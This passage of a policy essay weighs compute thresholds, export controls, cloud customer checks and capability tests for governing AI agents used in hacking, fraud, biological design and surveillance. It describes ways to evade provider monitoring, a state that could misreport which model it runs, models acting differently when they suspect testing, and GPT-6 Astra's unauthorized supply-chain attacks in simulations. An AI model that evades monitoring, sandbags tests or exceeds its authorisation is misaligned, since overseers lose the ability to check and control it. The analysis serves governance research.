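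Chip rules also depend on knowing where the chips are. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted NVIDIA chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. At 25 megawatts per 20,000 chips, the figure Sastry and colleagues gave for a large cluster, that would be about 1.2 million chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) bases part of the case on trade statistics. The value of servers that China records as imports from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records as exports to China. China counts where goods were made and Taiwan counts where they go first, so servers that reach China through other countries appear in China's figure but not in Taiwan's.

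Many of those servers are ordinary ones that anyone may sell to China. But shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged roughly $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far more than an ordinary server costs. SemiAnalysis's total is an estimate, and the company sells detailed data on this trade, so there is reason for caution about the exact number. But the trade figures make it hard to believe that the leak is small. Nanos and colleagues add that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

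### Two measures that do not rest on compute alone

On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the country's catalog of export-controlled technologies. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, ranging from advanced large models to agents (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*). The draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26, which companies could still sell abroad if they follow the required procedure.

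Large models reportedly go on the restricted list if their training took 10^26 FLOP or if they meet other tests. A model trained with less compute can therefore still be listed, which partly addresses Hooker's criticism. Agents have their own entries. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in Chinese state media, the draft would ban exports of agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defense or core government work. It would also ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data.

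The entry covers these agents based on whom they serve. An agent that helps to run a power grid would be covered even if its model took a millionth of the compute used for a frontier model. This test reflects how agents create risk better than a FLOP count does, at least for the risk China seems to have in mind, that foreigners will learn how its sensitive systems work. It doesn't address the danger that an agent poses to others. For example, it would not cover a hacking agent sold abroad that has never served a Chinese ministry or power company.

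Much of the effect of the 10^26 line depends on whether the final version counts publishing an open-weight model as an export. Chinese companies publish the most capable open-weight models, which become available in every country once they are published. If publication counts, the line could slow the spread of the strongest open models more than any American rule has. Otherwise, it will mainly affect sales of technology between companies.

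In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign parties from using two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Center's *Weekly Report on Trade-Related Measures and Legal Services* (2026) covered the ban in its June 22 issue and reported in a later issue that the department had withdrawn it by July 6.

This order named two products and specified who could not use them, rather than counting anything. It therefore applied directly to access to a capable model, which agents need. It was also quick to impose and undo, whereas a government can't recall a chip from a foreign data center in two weeks, and nobody can recall published weights.

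But a ban on foreign users treats a hostile intelligence service the same as an allied country's hospital, which may need the best model to find weaknesses in its own systems. The developer also has to work out which users are foreign, including those who hide behind American accounts. The order also went against BIS's general, long-standing position that no export takes place when a foreigner uses software on an American server without being able to download it.

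Even if the ban had stayed in place, it would have delayed foreign attackers only until they could get a comparable model elsewhere. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was comparable on three of AISI's simulated networks, came out after five months.

### Checks on the people who run models

If training rules miss much of what agents do, governments could put duties on the companies that run models or rent out the hardware. Ansari recounts a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud companies to verify the identity of customers who buy computing power for advanced AI development, as banks must do with their customers to prevent money laundering. Heim and other colleagues later suggested that cloud companies could also keep records, check what customers report and cut off those who break the rules.

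These checks are easiest for training, where a few large customers rent thousands of chips for months. Inference is much more fragmented. If a service handles a million runs a day like the hypothetical agent's, with 35 requests each, it receives 35 million requests a day, most of them written by software. A company can verify an account when a customer opens it, but it can't investigate every request, and LLMjacking gets around the account check by using someone else's account.

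Providers can also monitor what their users do. Of these measures, only monitoring covers an agent's behavior, and it has helped Google shut down several hacking campaigns. But an attacker can break a task into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over many accounts, or run the most revealing ones on a local model. Monitoring also intrudes on privacy far more than a record of training runs does, because it involves reading what people ask. Ansari considers the law on monitoring less developed than the technology.

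Under staged access, a developer gives vetted users, such as software companies and security agencies, access to a new model before everyone else. This gives defenders time to prepare, but only until people can download an equivalent model. It also favors organizations that are easy to vet. A small water utility is unlikely to get early access, though it may benefit if it runs software that the first users repair.

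Ansari tries to establish which measures of this kind are technically possible. The paper describes 20 mechanisms for governing models while they run, grouped by whether they monitor what happens, verify claims about it or enforce limits. One mechanism is reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Ansari rates each mechanism from 1, for technology that a major provider already uses, to 4, for an idea with no working version. Where sources disagreed, Ansari followed the more pessimistic source.

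Fifteen of the 20 have a technical basis in commercial use today. This is encouraging, but a top rating requires only that the underlying technology is in production, and a finished safeguard needs more than that. For example, providers log each customer's token use for billing, but a regulator may have no right to see those logs, and an attacker with a hundred accounts will appear in them as a hundred small customers.

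The ratings are based on evidence from four vendors and largely on one person's judgment. A second rater scored seven of the mechanisms, agreeing exactly on five and rating the other two one step more pessimistically. That is reasonable agreement for so small a sample, though it leaves the exact count of 15 somewhat uncertain.

Ansari then considers who might try to defeat each mechanism, distinguishing four roles (the developer, the company that runs the model, the user, and someone who modifies the model or builds a scaffold for it) and three levels of skill. The mechanisms work when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or moderate skill. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, because the state controls the servers and could report running one model while running another.

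This result limits what rules for running models can do for national security. Such rules can hinder ordinary criminals who depend on commercial services, which may prevent a lot of harm. They offer little protection against a foreign intelligence service with its own data center unless there is an independent way to inspect the hardware.

Open-weight models are the other limit. Ansari's ratings cover major commercial providers, and Ansari treats models on private hardware as a gap in coverage without rating them separately. Someone who has the weights can train away a model's refusals. Controls outside the model, such as a hosting company's monitoring, can still work after that, but only if the model runs on that company's servers.

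Cloud companies could still check many users of the largest open models, because most people who want to run Kimi K3 will rent the 18 or so H100s it needs. But 18 chips are about a fortieth of the November threshold, and a company renting them for a hacking agent looks much like one renting them for customer service. Customer checks would also miss anyone running a smaller model on a gaming card, since that doesn't involve a cloud company.

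The PLA is interested in running Chinese models on isolated networks. Both limits apply there, because the state runs the model itself and already has the weights.

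## How to assess compute and risk together

Measuring compute shows who could train a large model or run many agents, but not whether a particular agent can do a particular kind of harm or what each success would cost. To assess that, evaluators have to test the agent on the harmful task at several levels of inference compute, then determine who could run it and what else they would need.

### Four measures and their mistakes

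Whatever a government measures to decide which AI systems to examine, it will flag some harmless systems and pass some dangerous ones.

| Measure | Harmless systems it would flag | Dangerous systems it would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute alone | Large models with no dangerous skills | Small models good enough for fraud; specialized biological models |
| Weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute | Long runs on ordinary work | Short runs that are enough to do harm |
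| Capability tests | Models that succeed only under easy test conditions | Models whose testers used too small a budget or a poor scaffold |
| Added risk over existing tools | Models that help with one step while another step remains the obstacle | A series of small improvements, none of them alarming alone |

Bommasani and colleagues recognize that training compute is a practical measure because developers can estimate it in advance and outsiders may be able to check it, but they advise against using it alone. Text, image and other models need very different amounts of compute, and better training methods would force governments to update any threshold often. Training compute also doesn't reflect how a developer distributes a model or how people use it, so it is a weak guide to risk. Developers are also shifting compute from training to inference. Distillation makes it hard to decide what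 to count, because a small model may have taken 10^23 FLOP to train, while the large model whose answers it learned from may have taken 10^26. They conclude that training compute may work best as an easy initial filter, if governments use it at all.

More broadly, they advise matching the measure to the purpose of the rule. A rule against misuse could use test results, and a rule about disruption to society could use the number of people who depend on a model. But a developer gets test results only after training a model and user numbers only after releasing it, whereas it knows roughly how much compute the model will take before training starts. A rule about how to prepare training data has to apply before training, so it can't be based on test results or user numbers.

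The filter will also flag more and more models for closer examination. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. The regulator will need far more staff to find out which of these models deserve attention.

A government could correct for better training methods by using effective compute, one of the alternatives considered in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Effective compute is the number of operations used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some base year. But estimates of the yearly gain range from 3-fold to 60-fold, so after three years the correction could be from 27-fold to 216,000-fold.

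Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose adding inference to the measure:

combined measure = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

They call this straightforward but imperfect. With logarithms to base 10, ten times more training compute adds a to the total and ten times more inference compute adds b, so the ratio of b to a measures how well inference compute replaces training compute. Ord's exchange rate, in which ten times more inference is worth three to ten times more pre-training, puts that ratio between about 0.5 and 1. MIRI's figures for science questions put it at about 1.5. The ratio is zero on tasks where extra inference has stopped helping.

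Even with the right weights, the sum would rank some harmless tasks above dangerous ones. Suppose a and b are both 1. A hacking attempt that processes 100 million tokens on the hypothetical model with 40 billion active parameters scores 43.8, while the Bun rewrite, run on the same model, scores 45.6. The sum roughly measures how much ability someone applied to a task, but it doesn't account for what the task was. The user also chooses how much inference compute to use, so a regulator would have to assume an amount to calculate the sum when a developer releases a model.

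Two other proposals keep the training threshold but adjust it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) compares the inference compute a developer uses with the normal amount for a model of that size. A model trained with 10^24 operations normally uses about 10^11 per request, so a developer who uses 10^14 is using 1,000 times the normal amount, which a regulator could take into account. In Forethought's paper, Ord suggests covering every model above 10^26 FLOP, plus models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, whose post-training lets them benefit from a lot of inference. A developer knows at release whether it did such post-training. But current models already reason at length, so in practice the lower threshold would apply to most of them.

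Capability tests indicate potential harm more directly than compute does. OpenAI defines its "Critical" level for cybersecurity by what a model can do, so a small model with the necessary skills would qualify just as a large one would. The main weakness of these tests is that a model's failure may be due more to the test than to a lack of capability.

Added risk is the extra harm people could do with a model compared with the tools they already have. The laboratory trial with 153 novices measured something close to this, because half of them had only the internet. Comparing each new model only with the last one can hide a large total increase in risk. If each release raises attackers' success rate by 5 percentage points, no single release looks alarming, but ten releases raise it by 50 points. Comparing every model with a fixed starting point, such as the tools available in 2023, avoids this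 problem.

If assessors compared only skill, they would also pass an open-weight model that matches a closed one. But AISI points out that a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model once it's released.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) raises the possibility of hybrid thresholds that combine compute and test results. A simple version would require full testing of every model above a certain amount of training compute, and of any model below that amount that does well on a short screening test.

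### Eight questions about one harmful task

The assessment below combines published methods and is not any one agency's procedure. It applies to a particular harmful task, because a model may be dangerous for one task and useless for another.

1. What exactly is the harmful task?
2. How often does the agent succeed at several inference budgets?
3. What does a success cost?
4. What is the least hardware that would be enough?
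5. Who can get the model now, and how soon will others?
6. How does the harm grow with the number of runs?
7. What does the attacker need besides compute?
8. How much would defenders change the result?

A good definition of the task includes the target, what the attacker starts with and what counts as success. On Zero Energy, AISI told the agents to gain administrative control of the research systems, which a tester can check. A goal like "hacking" would be too vague. The measure of success should also be as close to the harm as possible. For fraud, it should be whether the attacker receives money, since many convincing emails earn nothing.

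### Success at several budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) show how to measure success across a range of token budgets. They gave six models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual limit, on tests of software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Software summarized long records, and the agent could submit an answer up to 999 times. In one version, the agent learned whether each answer was right, and in the other it learned only that it had been saved. They also used AISI's earlier hacking results.

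Larger token budgets helped a lot in software engineering, mathematics and hacking. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25 percent. On a set of medical conversations, where an agent can't easily check its own work, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

An assessor should give the agent the same feedback a real attacker would get. If the assessor immediately tells the agent which pathogen designs are right, the result will exaggerate what an attacker who has to wait for laboratory results could do.

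McFadyen and colleagues argue for testing agents at both large and small compute budgets, because the large ones indicate what a well-funded group could achieve and the small ones indicate how many people could misuse the model. Results also depend on how the agent uses its tokens. Splitting a budget among several short attempts worked best on questions the agent could answer without tools and worst on tasks in a persistent environment, such as a computer system, where each new attempt has to repeat earlier work.

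The time a person needs for a task gives a rough idea of how many tokens an agent needs. According to AISI, agents need thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. AISI also says that token use grows roughly in proportion to human time, which would mean only a 60-fold increase from a minute to an hour, so these figures are best read as orders of magnitude. No model finished The Last Ones, which takes an expert 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

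### Cost per success

If an attempt costs $40 and succeeds 20 percent of the time, an attacker needs five attempts on average, so a success costs $200:

cost per success = cost of one attempt ÷ probability of success = $40 ÷ 0.2 = $200

Erol, El and colleagues (2025) derive this in *Cost-of-Pass* from the rule that, if attempts are independent, the expected number needed to succeed is one divided by the probability of success. If the agent never succeeds, the cost is infinite.

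A model with a low price per token can still cost a lot per correct answer. To compare models fairly, Erol and colleagues let a human expert take over any problem where that is cheaper. On two-digit addition, OpenAI's o3-mini cost about 23 times as much as the small Llama 3.1 8B. But on problems from a difficult mathematics competition, the expected cost was $2.03 with o3-mini available and $15.33 with Llama, because the expert often had to take over from Llama.

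Comparing an agent's cost with a human expert's also helps to measure added risk. If an attacker could hire an expert for $2,400, an agent that costs $200 per success makes the attack 12 times cheaper. An agent that costs $5,000 per success adds little for that attacker, but it could matter to someone who can't find an expert to hire.

An attacker who spends the average of $200 may still fail. To have a 95 percent chance of at least one success, the attacker needs enough money for 14 attempts, or $560. The average can also hide large differences between targets. Suppose the agent succeeds 40 percent of the time against half of all targets and never against the other half. Its average success rate is still 20 percent, and a criminal who doesn't care which target they break into still pays about $200 per success. But someone who wants to break into one particular ministry will pay an average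 of $100 if it is in the first half, and will never succeed if it is in the second.

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* recommends cost per success especially for attackers who can try many systems and retry without consequences. They can afford to fail often, so even a low success rate may be dangerous. When failure has consequences, the formula needs another term:

cost per success = (cost of one attempt + probability of failure × cost of a failure) ÷ probability of success

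If each failure also costs the attacker $1,000, say because defenders block the servers used, the average cost per successful attack in the example rises to ($40 + 0.8 × $1,000) ÷ 0.2, or $4,200. Defenders can thus make a successful attack 21 times as expensive without lowering the success rate.

### From a test result to real harm

The minimum hardware needed for a task depends on the smallest model that succeeds at it often enough. An assessor has to check that the hardware can hold the model's parameters in memory, do the arithmetic, and read the parameters fast enough to meet any deadline. For phone fraud, the deadline is the hardest requirement to meet. Puri's simulations are a good example of how to do these checks.

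For access, the assessor needs to test the model with safeguards on, to find out what an ordinary customer could do, and with them off, to find out what a thief with the weights could do. It is harder to predict how long others will have to wait for the same abilities. In July 2026, AISI measured open-weight models as 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, but warned that this did not show whether their developers would match that spring's large jumps in ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results in November suggest that they could, at least on some tests.

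How harm grows with the number of runs depends on the type of harm. Doubling the number of fraudulent calls will probably about double the number of victims, until people become suspicious. But one successful pathogen design may be enough to cause serious harm, and the next hundred would add little. A government should therefore pay attention to the total volume of runs when the risk is fraud, but it has to prevent the first success when the risk is a pathogen.

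Defenders use AI agents too, but the same money may not help both sides equally. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), agents that spent more succeeded more often on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. On BOTS v1, an exercise in investigating attacks, extra spending brought no meaningful improvement, and the best score came from a cheaper run. This is only one defensive exercise, and agents that look for flaws in a company's own code may well benefit more from extra spending. Still, an assessor shouldn't assume that a bigger budget for defense cancels out a bigger budget for attack.

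### Four cases

The table applies the questions to four tasks. An entry is marked "measured" if it comes from a test or count, "estimated" if it rests on a calculation or judgment, and "unknown" if no study discussed so far gives a figure. The first row only defines the tasks.

| Question | Intrusion agent | Voice-clone fraud | Biological design | Mass surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Take over the research systems of a small, hardened company | Talk a victim into sending money | Design a harmful agent that someone can actually make | Read a billion people's messages daily and pick out dissidents |
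| Success | Measured: 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, without safeguards or active defenders | Unknown | Unknown for design; measured: no clear gain for novices in the laboratory | Unknown |
| Cost per success | Measured: about $168 at list prices | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown per dissident; estimated: a tenth of a cent per person per day for reading |
| Least hardware | Unknown for Astra; estimated: 18 H100s for the weaker Kimi K3 | Estimated: one to ten V100s | Estimated: one gaming card for most specialized models | Estimated: 23,000 H100s |
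| Access | Estimated: open-weight equivalent in 4 to 8 months | Measured: open models available now | Measured: 61.5 percent of tools rated potentially dangerous fully open | Estimated: states with large data centers |
| Growth of harm | Estimated: with each new victim | Estimated: in proportion to calls | Estimated: one success may be enough | Estimated: with the number of people watched |
| Other needs | Unknown: first access to the network | Unknown: voice samples, phone numbers, ways to collect the money | Measured in part: laboratory skill; unknown: materials | Unknown: access to messages, staff to act on the results |
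| Defense | Measured: 52 percent on evading detection for GPT-6 Astra; unknown: active defenders | Unknown: checks by banks and families | Unknown: screening of DNA orders | Unknown: encryption, legal limits |

The intrusion agent has the most measured entries, but it has not been tested against active defenders, which could change the result. If each attempt costs $168 and defenders stop nine out of ten, the attacker's cost per success would rise to only $1,680. To raise it to $100,000 by blocking alone, defenders would have to stop more than 99.8 percent of attempts. They therefore also need to impose consequences for failed attempts, for example by identifying the attackers.

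The hardware for voice-clone fraud is so cheap that better estimates of compute would hardly change the risk assessment. Puri cites a McAfee survey in which a quarter of American adults had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. This suggests the crime is common, but the survey doesn't measure how many calls it takes to find a victim. Banks and phone companies are better placed to find that out than researchers who estimate compute.

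For biology, a success rate for design would help, but it matters most whether anyone can complete every stage even once. The novice trial covered only laboratory work, and the specialized models cover only design. Multiplying the success rates of the two stages would be misleading because a group that is good at one is more likely to be good at the other.

Counting chips is most informative for surveillance. At $2 an hour per H100, reading everyone's messages would cost about $1.1 million a day, which a large state could easily pay. A low success rate would not protect the public and can mean more harm. If the model wrongly flagged 1 percent of a billion people, that would be ten million people. A company would probably abandon a product like that, but a government that doesn't mind punishing innocent people might keep it.

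### Where the method can go wrong

The most common error is to underestimate an agent by testing it with too little compute or a weak scaffold. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the longest hacking tasks that the best models could do reliably rose from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain and seems to be an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set AISI described earlier in 2026 was 12 hours. The larger budget also made progress over the past year look about 60 percent faster.

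More tokens don't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81 percent of the Cybench tasks it failed. Doubling the limit made almost no difference. An assessor who saw only that the agent kept running out of tokens would have concluded that the budget was too small, when the agent was making no progress.

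Testing only the newest model can also be a mistake, because an attacker can choose whichever available model is best at the task. According to AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the task set.

A model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. It might hold back and look less capable, or it might attack more readily because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The result is worrying, but it doesn't show how often the model would do the same outside a simulation. Testers can vary how realistic the setting looks and check whether the results change, but they can't be sure that even the most realistic version convinced the model.

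Prices are an unreliable guide to compute. AISI's estimate of $1.19 for a long attempt with DeepSeek V4 Pro is based on DeepSeek's own price list, but AISI ran the model through other providers and warns that real costs may differ. Evaluators should publish token counts and, if known, the model's active parameters alongside dollar figures, so that others can recalculate the cost when prices change.

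An agent's average success rate is a poor measure of its risk of rare catastrophes. If an agent causes no disasters in 1,000 test runs, its true disaster rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a service that handles a million runs a day would have 3,000 disasters daily. Small tests are imprecise even for common events. An agent that succeeds in all 12 of its attempts could still have a true success rate of only 78 percent.

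Testers can't run an agent enough times to rule out very rare events, so governments also need to learn from what happens when agents are in use. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harmful incidents, similar to those for aircraft and vaccines. Developers would have to report incidents, and users could choose to. They advise starting with a narrow list of harms, because too many trivial reports would hide the serious ones. Companies often fail to report even when the law requires it, and no reporting system can warn of a catastrophe that has never happened. But the reports could fill in several of the unknown entries for fraud and intrusion.

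### How evaluators choose budgets now

AISI now tests frontier models at several compute budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. It is working on a "minimum informative budget," the point at which more compute no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. It is also trying to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones. To save money, AISI has published a tool called optstop, which continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

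Ordinary benchmarks use much smaller token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues list typical limits of 16,000 tokens for the medical conversations, 64,000 for the expert-knowledge questions and 1 million for the mathematics problems. Their own limits were 10 million, 5 million and 10 million, respectively.

Some evaluators want instead to compare models fairly. *CT0*, a paper about a cybersecurity model, fixes the budget before testing and warns that a Cybench score published without one "measures the budget as much as the model" (*CT0* (2026)). A fixed budget is sensible for deciding which of two models is better, but an evaluator judging whether a model is dangerous also needs to know what it can do with a larger budget.

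Less is publicly known about how developers choose token and dollar limits for their tests. OpenAI's definition of Critical sets no such limit, so it leaves open whether an exploit that costs $50 to find should count the same as one that costs $5 million. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. Acting on that doubt is a reasonable way to handle incomplete testing, because a larger test budget might have resolved the doubt. In March 2026 the AI Security Institute found that some organizations reported the limits they used, but that reporting was inconsistent.

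Evaluators could match budgets to particular attackers, with tens of dollars for an individual, thousands for a criminal group and hundreds of thousands for a state. AISI's published tests on simulated networks mostly cover the lower end of that range, since typical attempts cost between about $1 and $430. The Bun rewrite, which cost $165,000, shows that agents can use far more money productively on some kinds of work. A state could spend that much on a single important target, but no public test shows what a hacking agent would achieve with a comparable budget.
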